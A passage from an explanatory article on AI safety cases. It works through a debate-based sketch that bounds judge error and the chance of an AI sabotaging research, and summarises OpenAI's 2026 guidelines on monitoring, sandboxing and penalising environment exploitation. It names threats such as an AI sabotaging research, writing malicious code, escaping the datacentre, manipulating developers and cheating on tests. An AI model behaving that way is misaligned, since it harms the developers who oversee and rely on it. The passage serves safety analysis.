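A claim about truth adds one assumption:

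> On the same questions, at most 9% of the system's answers are false. This also assumes that at most 5% of M's answers to these questions with this judge are false.

The new evidence concerns M and the judge. The developer must show that the rules for combining subclaims are sound and that terms keep their meaning from one subclaim to the next. It must also check the judge's replies on leaves sampled from trained debaters' arguments, and repeat the check when the debaters improve. Results from mathematics would support the 5% figure for mathematics. For questions whose answers nobody can establish, the developer may have no measurement, and the figure remains an assumption.

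A claim about outcomes has to describe the setting as well:

> In any one run of 100 actions, the chance that the system sabotages the research is at most 1%. This assumes that sabotage takes at least ten bad actions and that on average at most one action in 1,000 is bad. The bound holds however the bad actions cluster.

Even in the worst case, where bad actions always come in tens, an average of 0.1 bad actions per run means sabotage in at most 1% of runs. The permitted error rate is 0.1%, a ninetieth of the 9% in the claim about truth, so a developer who has established only that claim can't make the claim about sabotage. Evidence that errors are independent wouldn't be enough either, since a 9% error rate would still give a 41% chance of sabotage in each run.

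The outcome claim also requires threat modelling and attempted attacks to justify the figure of ten, tests of the isolation between runs, and an error rate measured on actions rather than on answers to questions. The claim covers only sabotage through research papers. The sketch lists malicious code and escape from the datacentre as separate threats. A second copy of the system, which advises the developers directly, needs its own argument because it might manipulate them.

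The 1% limit also applies to one run, and a developer planning 100 runs would have to state the risk for all of them.

### What OpenAI's 2026 safety cases rely on

OpenAI began describing its own use of safety cases in autumn 2026. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, says developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and offers initial guidelines for what they should contain.

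The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarises the guidelines under the headings of alignment training, containment and monitoring. Debate is not among the measures it describes, which include removing tasks that reward cheating, penalising models that exploit their test environments, strengthening sandboxes, keeping tamper-proof records and pausing a run automatically when a monitor raises an alarm. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment, so they contain no claim like the sketch's third or fourth.

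By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases as a process. It also said it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so it relies heavily on security and sandboxing while training and testing models. These measures limit what a model can reach and do, so unlike the debate sketch, a safety argument based on them doesn't require the model's answers to be true.

None of this shows what Anthropic's or Google DeepMind's safety cases rest on. If one of them mentions debate, a reader can look for the protocol, the bound on the play gap and the assumed limit on the judge's error. However, the forum post *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* reports no consensus on when a safety case is adequate. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects that work on alignment safety cases has mostly tried to justify systems already built, whereas engineers in older industries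 use safety cases to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life. Following the older industries' approach for a system trained by debate would mean setting the permitted judge error before training and measuring the judge's actual error again whenever the debaters, the judge or the questions change.
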